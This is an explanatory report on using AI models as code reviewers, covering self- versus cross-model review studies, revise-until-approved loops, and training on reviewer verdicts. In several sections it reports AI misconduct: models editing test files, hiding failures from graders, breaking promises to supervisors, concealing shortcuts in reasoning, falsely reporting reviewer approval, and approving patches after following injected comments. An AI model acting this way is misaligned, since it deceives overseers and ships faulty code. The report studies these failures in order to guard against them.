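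Being able to write code doesn't guarantee that a model can review it. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge functions written by people and by the same models. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the incorrect functions. That model is now very old, and Pombal and colleagues found much higher accuracy with newer ones.

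A model is probably better at catching its own errors when it makes them inconsistently. It may use a wrong variable name in one attempt and not in the next, so it has a good chance of catching that slip when it reviews the code. If it has learned a rule incorrectly, it is likely to repeat the mistake in the review.

Suppose an author agent makes 20 errors, of which ten are slips and ten are violations of a company rule it wasn't given. The same model reviews the code and misses two of the slips and all ten violations, a miss rate of 60%. A second review by that model might catch the remaining two slips, but it would still miss the violations unless someone gave it the rule.

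## Does a fresh session or a different model help?

A team that worries about a model missing its own errors can have the model review the code in a fresh session, or it can use a different model. Either choice may change several things at once:

- the session: whether the reviewer sees the conversation in which the author agent wrote the code
- the information: whether the reviewer has the original request, other files or test results
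- the model: whether the reviewer has had the same training as the author
- the reviewer's ability: how well it finds defects in anyone's code

A fresh session loses the original request unless someone supplies it again. Replacing Claude with GPT almost certainly changes the reviewer's ability, so if the new reviewer finds more defects, it may have different blind spots or it may just be better at reviewing. If different blind spots explain the improvement, the team should choose a reviewer unlike its author agent. If ability explains it, the team should choose the best reviewer it can afford, even if the same model wrote the code.

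### Reviewing in the same session

The clearest evidence against same-session review comes from Khullar and colleagues, who found that models judged their own patches less accurately in the conversation where they wrote them than in a new one. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches in a conversation that presented them as Claude's own. Claude scored 0.99, the same as models that rated their own patches in a new conversation. A fresh session therefore helped GPT-5 as much as handing the review to Claude would have, although scores this close to 1 leave little room for a different model to do better.

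A team could easily overlook this weakness, because a same-session reviewer looks fine when tested on someone else's code. Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. In one setting, models that had followed malicious instructions hidden in a project's comments were five times as likely to approve the resulting patch if they reviewed it in the same session.

Same-session review may also fail to improve the code. In a small comparison in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), patches for 33 of 44 real software tasks passed before review, and 32 passed after an ordinary review that continued the same conversation.

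### Planted errors: one model or two?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared same-session, fresh-session and cross-model review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each document, 150 in total, using separate sessions. Song ran each of ten review setups three times on every document, for a total of 900 sessions.

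The main measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A reviewer with 30% precision and 30% recall has an F1 of 30%, while one with 60% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 17%.

| Reviewer | F1 with the original request | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 27.1% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session, second look | 21.7% | |
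| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

The fresh session without the request scored 1.5 points higher than the same session, but the difference was not significant. When Claude had the request in both cases, the fresh session scored lower than the same session. Only the second look in the same session did significantly worse than the fresh session without the request.

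Song's earlier study, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reported a clear benefit from fresh sessions. That result came from the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the same session 25.7%. In the second run, the same session scored higher, 28.6% to 25.0%.

GPT-5.4's lead over Claude in a fresh session wasn't significant either, and it came from the tutorials. On code, Claude scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 at most 37.2%.

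Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The difference is significant, but it doesn't show that mixing models was the cause, because GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 documents with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

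There is some sign that the models tended to miss different errors. Of the errors found by at least one of two sessions, 52% to 62% were found by both when the sessions ran the same model, compared with 37% to 46% when they ran different models. But together, the two different models still found less than the 64% of errors we would expect if they had missed errors independently.

A larger problem for the experiment is that Claude planted the errors on purpose. They weren't misunderstandings it had while writing, so a fresh Claude session had no particular reason to share them. The experiment can show which reviewers find planted errors, but not whether Claude overlooks the mistakes it makes naturally.

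Song also discloses serious faults in the records:

- The 360 same-model reviews survive only as summaries that another Claude session wrote. Song has no raw output for them and no record of the exact prompts, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp.
- In one same-session run, 92% of the findings appear word for word in the script that created the files, so they may not be genuine review output. Song excluded this run. Including it would lower the same-session score from 27.1% to 24.5%.
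- GPT-5.4 could read files in its working directory, and nobody recorded which directory that was. Its findings never mention the answer files, but it could have had access to them.
- The scoring program looks for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English.

The last two faults could both have favoured GPT-5.4. Song also left out 14 cross-model reviews that crashed or returned unreadable output. A team using those models would have to rerun such reviews.

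### Reviewers that rewrite the code

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested code review on mistakes the models made themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run code, and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. The researchers checked the programs with hidden tests before and after review.

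| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Both reviewers significantly improved GPT-5.5's programs, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's programs significantly worse. Claude's review of its own work fixed three programs and broke three others, leaving no net change.

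The researchers recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5 and not the reverse, but in a direct comparison of the two orders (89.7% against 82.8%), the difference wasn't significant. The study is better evidence of how review affects each model's drafts than of which order produces better final code.

Some of the damage came from unnecessary rewriting. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working method for calculating medians with one that failed. In another, it deleted a check in its own code that protected an edge case. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it required the reviewer to output a program every time but not to decide first whether the draft needed changing. Jin and Chen found that models also tend to reject correct code. A reviewer that can rewrite the code can turn such a false alarm into a bug, while a wrong comment does no harm unless someone acts on it.

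Requiring the reviewer to return a whole program also makes it hard to tell whether it reviewed the draft or started again. Claude solved 91.4% of the problems by itself and 89.7% when reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, so it could have ignored the drafts and scored about as well. Having Claude write the program by itself cost 23 cents per problem, compared with 44 cents for a GPT-5.5 draft and a Claude review.

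GPT-5.5 and Claude each wrote and reviewed programs, so adding up their results roughly separates the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better reviewer. With self-review, 204 of the 232 programs passed (98 by GPT-5.5 and 106 by Claude). With review by the other model, 200 passed (104 and 96). Both totals include 116 reviews by each model, so neither benefits more from the better reviewer. Without review, 189 passed. The gap between 204 and 200 is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a different model reviews code better than the model that wrote it.

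### Review of patches for real issues

Shakhabov (2026), in *Autonomous Code Review*, used 12 real GitHub issues from five projects instead of programming problems. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote patches for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to review, and they also swapped roles. After each review, the author agent decided which findings to accept and could revise its patch. Of the 48 planned runs, 40 finished. In those runs, no review changed whether a patch passed the hidden tests. Four patches passed both before and after review, and the other 36 failed both times.

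This is very weak evidence about review, because the models received only the title for nine of the 12 issues, and a reviewer that doesn't know what the code should do can hardly point out what is missing. People had edited the descriptions of those nine issues after the fix, so the full text might have revealed the solution. None of the 30 finished runs on these issues passed.

That leaves ten finished runs on three issues, and only six of those runs started with a failing patch. If reviews normally fixed one failing patch in four, there would be an 18% chance of seeing no fixes in six independent attempts, and these attempts weren't independent, since they came from so few issues. The other four runs started with passing patches, which is far too few to show how often a review breaks working code.

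The reviewer had no tools and only one turn to examine the diff. In five of the eight unfinished runs, the system tested the initial patch but lost the result. The experiment also had no same-model reviewer, so even a large effect wouldn't have shown whether the different provider caused it.

The three experiments differ too much for their results to be averaged:

| | Song | Xiang and colleagues | Shakhabov |
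|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Planted | Made by the author model | Made by the author model |
| Reviewer's job | List errors | Return a final program | List findings for the author agent |
| Same-model review for comparison | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer could run the code | Unclear | No | No |
| Reviewers of matched ability | No | No | Not tested |
| What counted as success | Finding a planted error | Passing hidden tests | Passing hidden tests |

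### Is it the difference or the ability?

Most of the measurable benefit of using a different model seems to come from the reviewer's ability. Much of the advantage of Song's mixed pair came from a reviewer that found more errors to begin with, and the mixed pairs of Xiang and colleagues did no better than self-review once both models had served in both roles.

Using a different model as the reviewer is not enough to improve results. In Tanveer (2026), *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 mathematics problems and could revise each answer once after a review. The reviewer was Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another company that could solve almost none of the problems. Its reviews of all 100 answers did not change any result.

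Reviews by a stronger outside model, gpt-oss-20b, raised the score to 64, while Gemini's reviews of its own answers raised it to 58, a difference that isn't significant. Gemini rejected 85% of its wrong answers and 35% of its right ones. The outside model rejected 56% of the wrong answers and only 2% of the right ones, but Tanveer counted its unreadable reviews (16 of the 100) as acceptances, which may understate its false alarms. Of the 18 correct answers Gemini had rejected, it left 15 unchanged and made the other three wrong.

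A test on chip designs suggests that another session of the same model adds little. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models judge correct and buggy versions of 114 designs. Three models judged every version five times, and all five verdicts agreed in 93% to 94% of cases. Taking the majority verdict didn't make any of the three more accurate. A vote among three models from different companies was right 97.4% of the time, the same as the best single model.

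The best evidence that difference matters comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who studied 37 models on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. They measured how much a checker could improve a model's results if the model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

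If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers a checker accepts from it are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Gains also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

Part of this pattern could arise simply because a strong model that checks its own answers has few errors to remove, while the answers from other families include those of much weaker models. But Lu and colleagues also found that better problem-solvers wrongly accepted a larger share of the bad answers from their own family, and a smaller share of those from other families. The number of errors can't explain this difference, though a strong model's errors may be harder to spot. The study didn't include programming, and its models are now old.

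Even if using a different model helps, the companies behind two models are a poor guide to how different the models are. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, in a fact-checking experiment, the errors of a Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model from Alibaba were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. A team would learn more by running both candidate reviewers on its own past bugs and comparing which ones each misses.

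### An experiment that would separate them

A better experiment would start with two models that find about the same share of bugs in other people's code. Both would write patches for the same real issues, and both would review all the patches in fresh sessions with the same information. The effect of using a different model would then be

average miss rate on own errors − average miss rate on the other model's errors

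Suppose model A misses 30% of its own errors and 20% of B's, while B misses 40% of its own and 30% of A's. On average, the models miss 35% of their own errors and 25% of each other's, so using the other model as reviewer prevents 10 misses per 100 errors. Each model counts once as reviewer in each average, which largely cancels any remaining gap in ability. The experiment should compare false alarms in the same way, because a reviewer can lower its miss rate by rejecting almost everything.

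The errors have to be natural, both because of the problem with Song's planted errors and because artificial bugs are easier to find. On 42 designs that had both kinds, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones.

Both reviewers also need the same budget. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 agent-written patches to Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. The small Haiku 5.5 accepted 78% of the wrong patches at low effort and 51% at high effort. The much stronger Opus 5.5 accepted 67% at low effort, although its low-effort reviews cost more than five times as much as Haiku's high-effort ones. If an experiment gave two models different budgets, researchers could easily mistake the effect of extra effort for that of a different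 point of view.

These reviewers could run the code and write their own tests, and they rejected few correct patches. But even the best setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong ones. That figure may overstate the reviewers' errors, because for 32 of the 55 patches the issue may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. The study also can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one, since all three reviewers came from one company and none reviewed a matched set of its own patches.

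Reviewers should be able to run code because that can correct a false belief they share with the author. A model that misunderstands a library function when writing code will probably misunderstand it again when reviewing that code, unless it runs the function and sees the result.

No published study combines all of this. The closest is *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), in which agents had to move whole projects to a new language, framework, platform or build system without changing what the software did. Of 520 attempts, 88 passed every fixed test and an audit of whether the move had really taken place. Six verifier agents then had an hour each to find a difference between the old and new versions of each project. A complaint counted only if the verifier supplied a test that passed on the old version and repeatedly failed on the new one, which rules out most false alarms.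 The verifiers found a fault in 60 of the 88.

Verifiers broke submissions from their own model family about as often as those from other families (33.9% versus 34.3%), while changing the verifier's model moved the rate by about 30 percentage points. Hong and colleagues didn't match the models' ability, and the families' submissions may have differed in quality, but this is still the strongest evidence that a capable reviewer that can run code can check its own family's work as well as other families'.

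The verifiers' success may not carry over to new features, because they had the old program to show them the right behaviour. The web shop has no old program to show that an order of exactly 100 euros should ship free. If the author and the reviewer both misread "100 euros or more" as "more than 100 euros", the reviewer can run the code with an order of exactly 100 euros, see a fee of 5 euros, and consider it correct.

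## What happens when code is revised or trained until the reviewer approves?

An author agent can revise its code after each review and resubmit it until the reviewer approves. Each resubmission gives the reviewer another chance to catch a fault, but the process ends the first time the reviewer misses it and approves the code.

### How a fault gets through on the fifth attempt

Suppose that a reviewer passes a faulty revision 10% of the time, independently at each attempt. If the author agent never fixes the fault, the chance that it gets through within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The result changes a great deal under other assumptions:

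| Chance that the fault gets through within | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random misses, fault never fixed | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| Fixed misses, same fault every time | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Random misses, half of all rejections lead to a fix | 10% | 17% | 18% | 18% |

If a reviewer always overlooks certain faults and always catches the others, resubmitting code with the same fault doesn't change the result. Real reviewers are only partly this consistent. In Mahmud's test on chip designs, five verdicts on the same design nearly always agreed, but in Song's experiment, two sessions of one model often found different errors.

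Missing the same faults every time limits the risk only while the fault in the code stays the same. If each revision replaces one fault with another, each new fault may be one that the reviewer always misses, and the risk can rise back towards 41%.

The bottom row assumes that the reviewer's comments really do help. If m is the reviewer's miss rate and f is the chance that a rejection leads to a fix, the chance that the fault ever gets through is

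m / (m + f − mf)

If the reviewer misses a fault in 10% of reviews and the author agent fixes a reported fault in 50% of attempts, 18% of the initially faulty changes that get approved still contain the fault, however many attempts the agent gets. This assumes that the fix introduces no new fault and that the reviewer then approves the corrected code. A reviewer that raises false alarms will also send back correct code, and the author agent may break it while trying to address the comment.

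Code comments can also make faulty code more convincing without fixing it. Suppose the reviewer asks whether `total > 100` should include orders of exactly 100 euros. An author agent that has misread the request might respond by adding a comment that free shipping starts above 100 euros. The code would still be wrong, but the error would now look deliberate. If such edits raised the reviewer's miss rate from 10% on the first attempt to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% on the next four, the fault would have a 68% chance of getting through within five attempts.

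For this reason, a rising score from the same reviewer is weak evidence of better work. *HLER* (2026), a study of agents that write economics papers, tracked a reviewer agent's scores over 12 runs. The average rose from 4.8 out of 10 for first drafts to 6.3 for final ones. Clarity improved by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3. The revisions may well have improved the papers, but the agent that scored them had also requested the changes.

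*FormaTheoria* (2026) has a similar problem. Its agents translated mathematical texts into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a review agent sent each section back for revision until it approved the translation. It accepted three of 14 sections in the first round, seven of the remaining 11 in the second, and the last four within two more rounds. A reviewer that approved at random would have accepted about the same share each time, so the revisions probably changed something that this one could detect. They may have made the translations more accurate or merely more acceptable to this reviewer. The paper notes that the figures don't establish the reviewer's accuracy, which would require an independent assessment of the accepted sections.

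### Starting again instead of revising

Some systems discard a rejected attempt and have the author agent start from scratch. If the author agent is right in a share a of its attempts, and the reviewer passes a share s of the right ones and m of the wrong ones, then

share of approved attempts that are right = as / (as + (1 − a)m)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so more attempts make an approval more likely without making the approved code more reliable. With s at 85% and m at 10%, 97% of approved attempts are right on a task that the author agent gets right 80% of the time, but only 49% are right on a task that it gets right 10% of the time. Hard tasks also need the most attempts, so a long series of rejections is a warning that the code eventually approved may be wrong.

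Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using unit tests instead of a model as the checker. The tests came from HumanEval and MBPP, and they miss some incorrect programs. The paper concluded that no number of retries would let a weak model match the first attempt of a sufficiently strong one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, because after that the harm from incorrect programs that passed outweighed the benefit of finding more correct ones. The models are old, but the same reasoning applies to any checker that sometimes passes faulty code.

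### How to limit the damage

A team can cap the number of review rounds and hand the change to a person when the author agent reaches the cap. In the table's bottom row, two rejections are enough to get 75% of the faults that the reviewer keeps catching fixed, so a cap of three reviews loses little. The cap should apply to the task rather than the pull request, because the agent could otherwise get a new set of attempts by opening another pull request.

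The change then needs a final check that the author agent hasn't seen, such as hidden tests or a reviewer whose comments never reached it. If this check misses 20% of faults, and its misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, the 41% falls to about 8%. That benefit shrinks if the author agent sees the results and tries again, so a person should handle any failure at this stage.

*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a stricter way to end the loop. A reviewer has to find no flaws on its first pass, and a critic has to agree at once. If there is any back-and-forth between them, the change has to be edited and reviewed again. After both approve, the system runs any existing tests before it commits the change.

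The paper overstates first-pass approval by describing it as a guarantee of quality. If the reviewer and the critic each pass a faulty revision 10% of the time, and their misses are independent, the chance that both pass it is 1% in one round and about 5% over five rounds. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, those chances rise to 5.5% and about 25%. Requiring both to approve also makes further rounds more likely, since an objection from either agent starts another.

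Whoever merges the change should also see the rejected attempts. Suppose that 10% of changes are faulty, and that the reviewer approves 10% of faulty changes and 85% of sound ones, with errors that are independent from one review to the next. A change approved on the first review has a 1.3% chance of being faulty. If the reviewer rejects the same code once before approving it, the chance is 7.3%, and after four rejections it is 94%. A merge gate that checks only the latest verdict would accept all three changes.

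Revisions between the verdicts make the calculation less exact, so the record should include the reviewer's objections and what the author agent changed in response. If an objection to unchanged code disappeared, a person should look at it. The review system should write the record, because author agents have sometimes falsely reported that a reviewer approved their work.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

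Repeated review affects which version of a change gets merged, while training alters the model that writes the code and so affects every change it writes later. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader is a review agent, the model learns to write code that the reviewer accepts, which may not be correct.

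Training can make a shortcut common even if the reviewer approves it only slightly more often than honest work. Suppose that an author model makes an honest attempt at a hard kind of task 95% of the time, and the reviewer approves 60% of these attempts. In the other 5%, the model hides the failure behind a broad error handler, and the reviewer approves 80% of those. In a simple form of training, the developer trains the model to imitate only the approved attempts. Each round then multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 80/60. The model would take the shortcut in 48% of its attempts after ten rounds and in 94% after 20. The approval rate would rise from 61% to 79%, so anyone who watched only that rate would think the model was improving.

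A reviewer that consistently misses the same kind of fault is more dangerous in training than one that misses faults at random, because the author model can learn to produce the kind that passes. If a reviewer passes one faulty program in ten at random, no kind of fault earns more reward than another. A reviewer that shares the author model's misunderstandings will also reward them.

Teams that never train a model can get a mild version of the same effect. For example, an author agent might add a note to its instruction file after each rejection. The notes could record real project rules or just this reviewer's preferences.

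### Do models learn to please their grader?

A model that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what the model believed about its grader. They used models from four stages of a single OpenAI o3 training run that did not include safety training.

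At each stage, the researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy adopts the style it associates with the grader, the grader has more influence than the users. The documents gave the grader and users opposite preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

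The researchers repeated this with two other matters of style, and with OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law as further authorities. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages of the model sided more with the grader. Their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The trend toward the grader was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

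In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded task completion and the leadership wanted honesty | Broke it when their preferences were reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

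The late model broke its promises 87% of the time, close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents had not taught it to do this. It mostly stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership supposedly preferred a finished task in that case.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks graded by unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. On one measure of style, Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Redwood's version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

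None of these experiments involved a reviewer of pull requests. The rising trend comes from a single training run, the tasks were mostly short, and the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The result applies most directly to a company that trains an author model on a reviewer's verdicts. A team that uses a finished model has reason to test whether the author agent works as carefully on things the reviewer doesn't check. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a capable model may realise it is being tested when its prompt states a grader's preference, so telling the agent what the reviewer wants may give misleading results.

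### When training puts pressure on a model's reasoning

A reviewer that reads the author agent's reasoning can find shortcuts that the diff doesn't show, but that reasoning can become less reliable as evidence if it affects the reward. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a training run in which the training signal acted directly on a model's written reasoning.

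During the run, the model used terms related to such shortcuts 61% less, but features of its solutions associated with them rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the pressure caused the change.

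The 61% measures how often certain terms appeared, so openly discussed shortcuts may have fallen by less. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and the pressure was on reasoning, whereas most code reviewers judge a diff. It is most comparable to code review when the reviewer also reads the author agent's log or description of the change, and its verdict is used as a reward. An author model that loses reward for writing "I hard-coded this value" can avoid the loss by leaving out the sentence. Developers can use logs to find and investigate shortcuts, but should not let the logs affect the score. Google's stated policy, which thezvi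 quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is similarly to avoid using its monitors' output as a training signal.

A developer can also train on a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes. It was at least the second independent incident of this kind at the company.

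### Training the reviewer too

Developers can also train the reviewer, but they then need a way to tell a good review from a convincing one. An early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the training. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three tries. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a model to predict these ratings and used its predictions as the reward for CriticGPT.

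Because the contractors knew about a real bug, they could check whether a critique had found it. When no bugs had been inserted, they agreed less about which critique was better, and the resulting critics performed worse.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques covered more real problems but also included more false ones and more nitpicks. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

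The inserted bugs were more severe than ChatGPT's own mistakes and harder for people to find. That comparison is a little unfair, because the sample of ChatGPT's own mistakes included only those that someone had already noticed. Still, a critic trained mainly on inserted bugs may be worse at catching the mistakes an author model makes.

Work from 2026 trains reviewers on the output of coding models and uses test results to judge the reviews. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), a verifier examines a coding agent's work and answers yes or no. Its reward is +1 if the answer matches the unit test results and −1 otherwise. This reward depends heavily on the mix of examples. If 90% of the work passed, a verifier that always answered yes would average 0.8.

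Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train the author model and the reviewer together. The reviewer, or critic, predicts whether programs will pass and explains likely problems. The author model learns from this feedback only when the critic's predictions match what happens when the programs run. Cao and He report better results on eight benchmarks than with prompted reviewers or training without a critic, and their method needed fewer program runs.

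*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) uses one model as both author and verifier. The author's reward comes from trusted tests. The verifier writes its own tests and gets a separate reward for how informative they are. The author can't raise its reward by getting the verifier to approve its code, because the verifier's verdict doesn't count towards that reward.

This limits the danger of training an author to get its reviewer's approval, but the training then depends on how good the trusted tests are. If those tests check shipping only for orders of 150 and 40 euros, they reward the author for writing `total > 100` and the reviewer for approving it. A company that trains on its own code therefore needs to audit the tests before using them as a reward.

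### Text inside the change

Text inside a change, such as a code comment or a document, can sway a model reviewer. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted such influence "in most test scenarios", so a team should limit the harm a swayed reviewer can do.

- **Few permissions.** The reviewer needs to read the repository and post comments. It doesn't need to edit the main branch, change settings or start a release. If it runs code, it should do so in a disposable environment without network access, or with access only to the services that the tests require.
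- **No secrets.** The environment should contain no passwords, access keys or customer data. Tests can use made-up accounts. The credential for posting comments should stay outside the environment in which the reviewer runs code.
- **Separate instructions.** The team should load the reviewer's instructions from a protected place that the pull request can't change, and pass the diff, description and comments to the reviewer as material to examine. Edits to the instructions should take effect only after the merge.

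Separating instructions from material makes it easier for the model to treat them differently, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The team should therefore enforce limits on permissions and secrets through account settings rather than the prompt, so that the limits still hold if the reviewer follows the wrong text.
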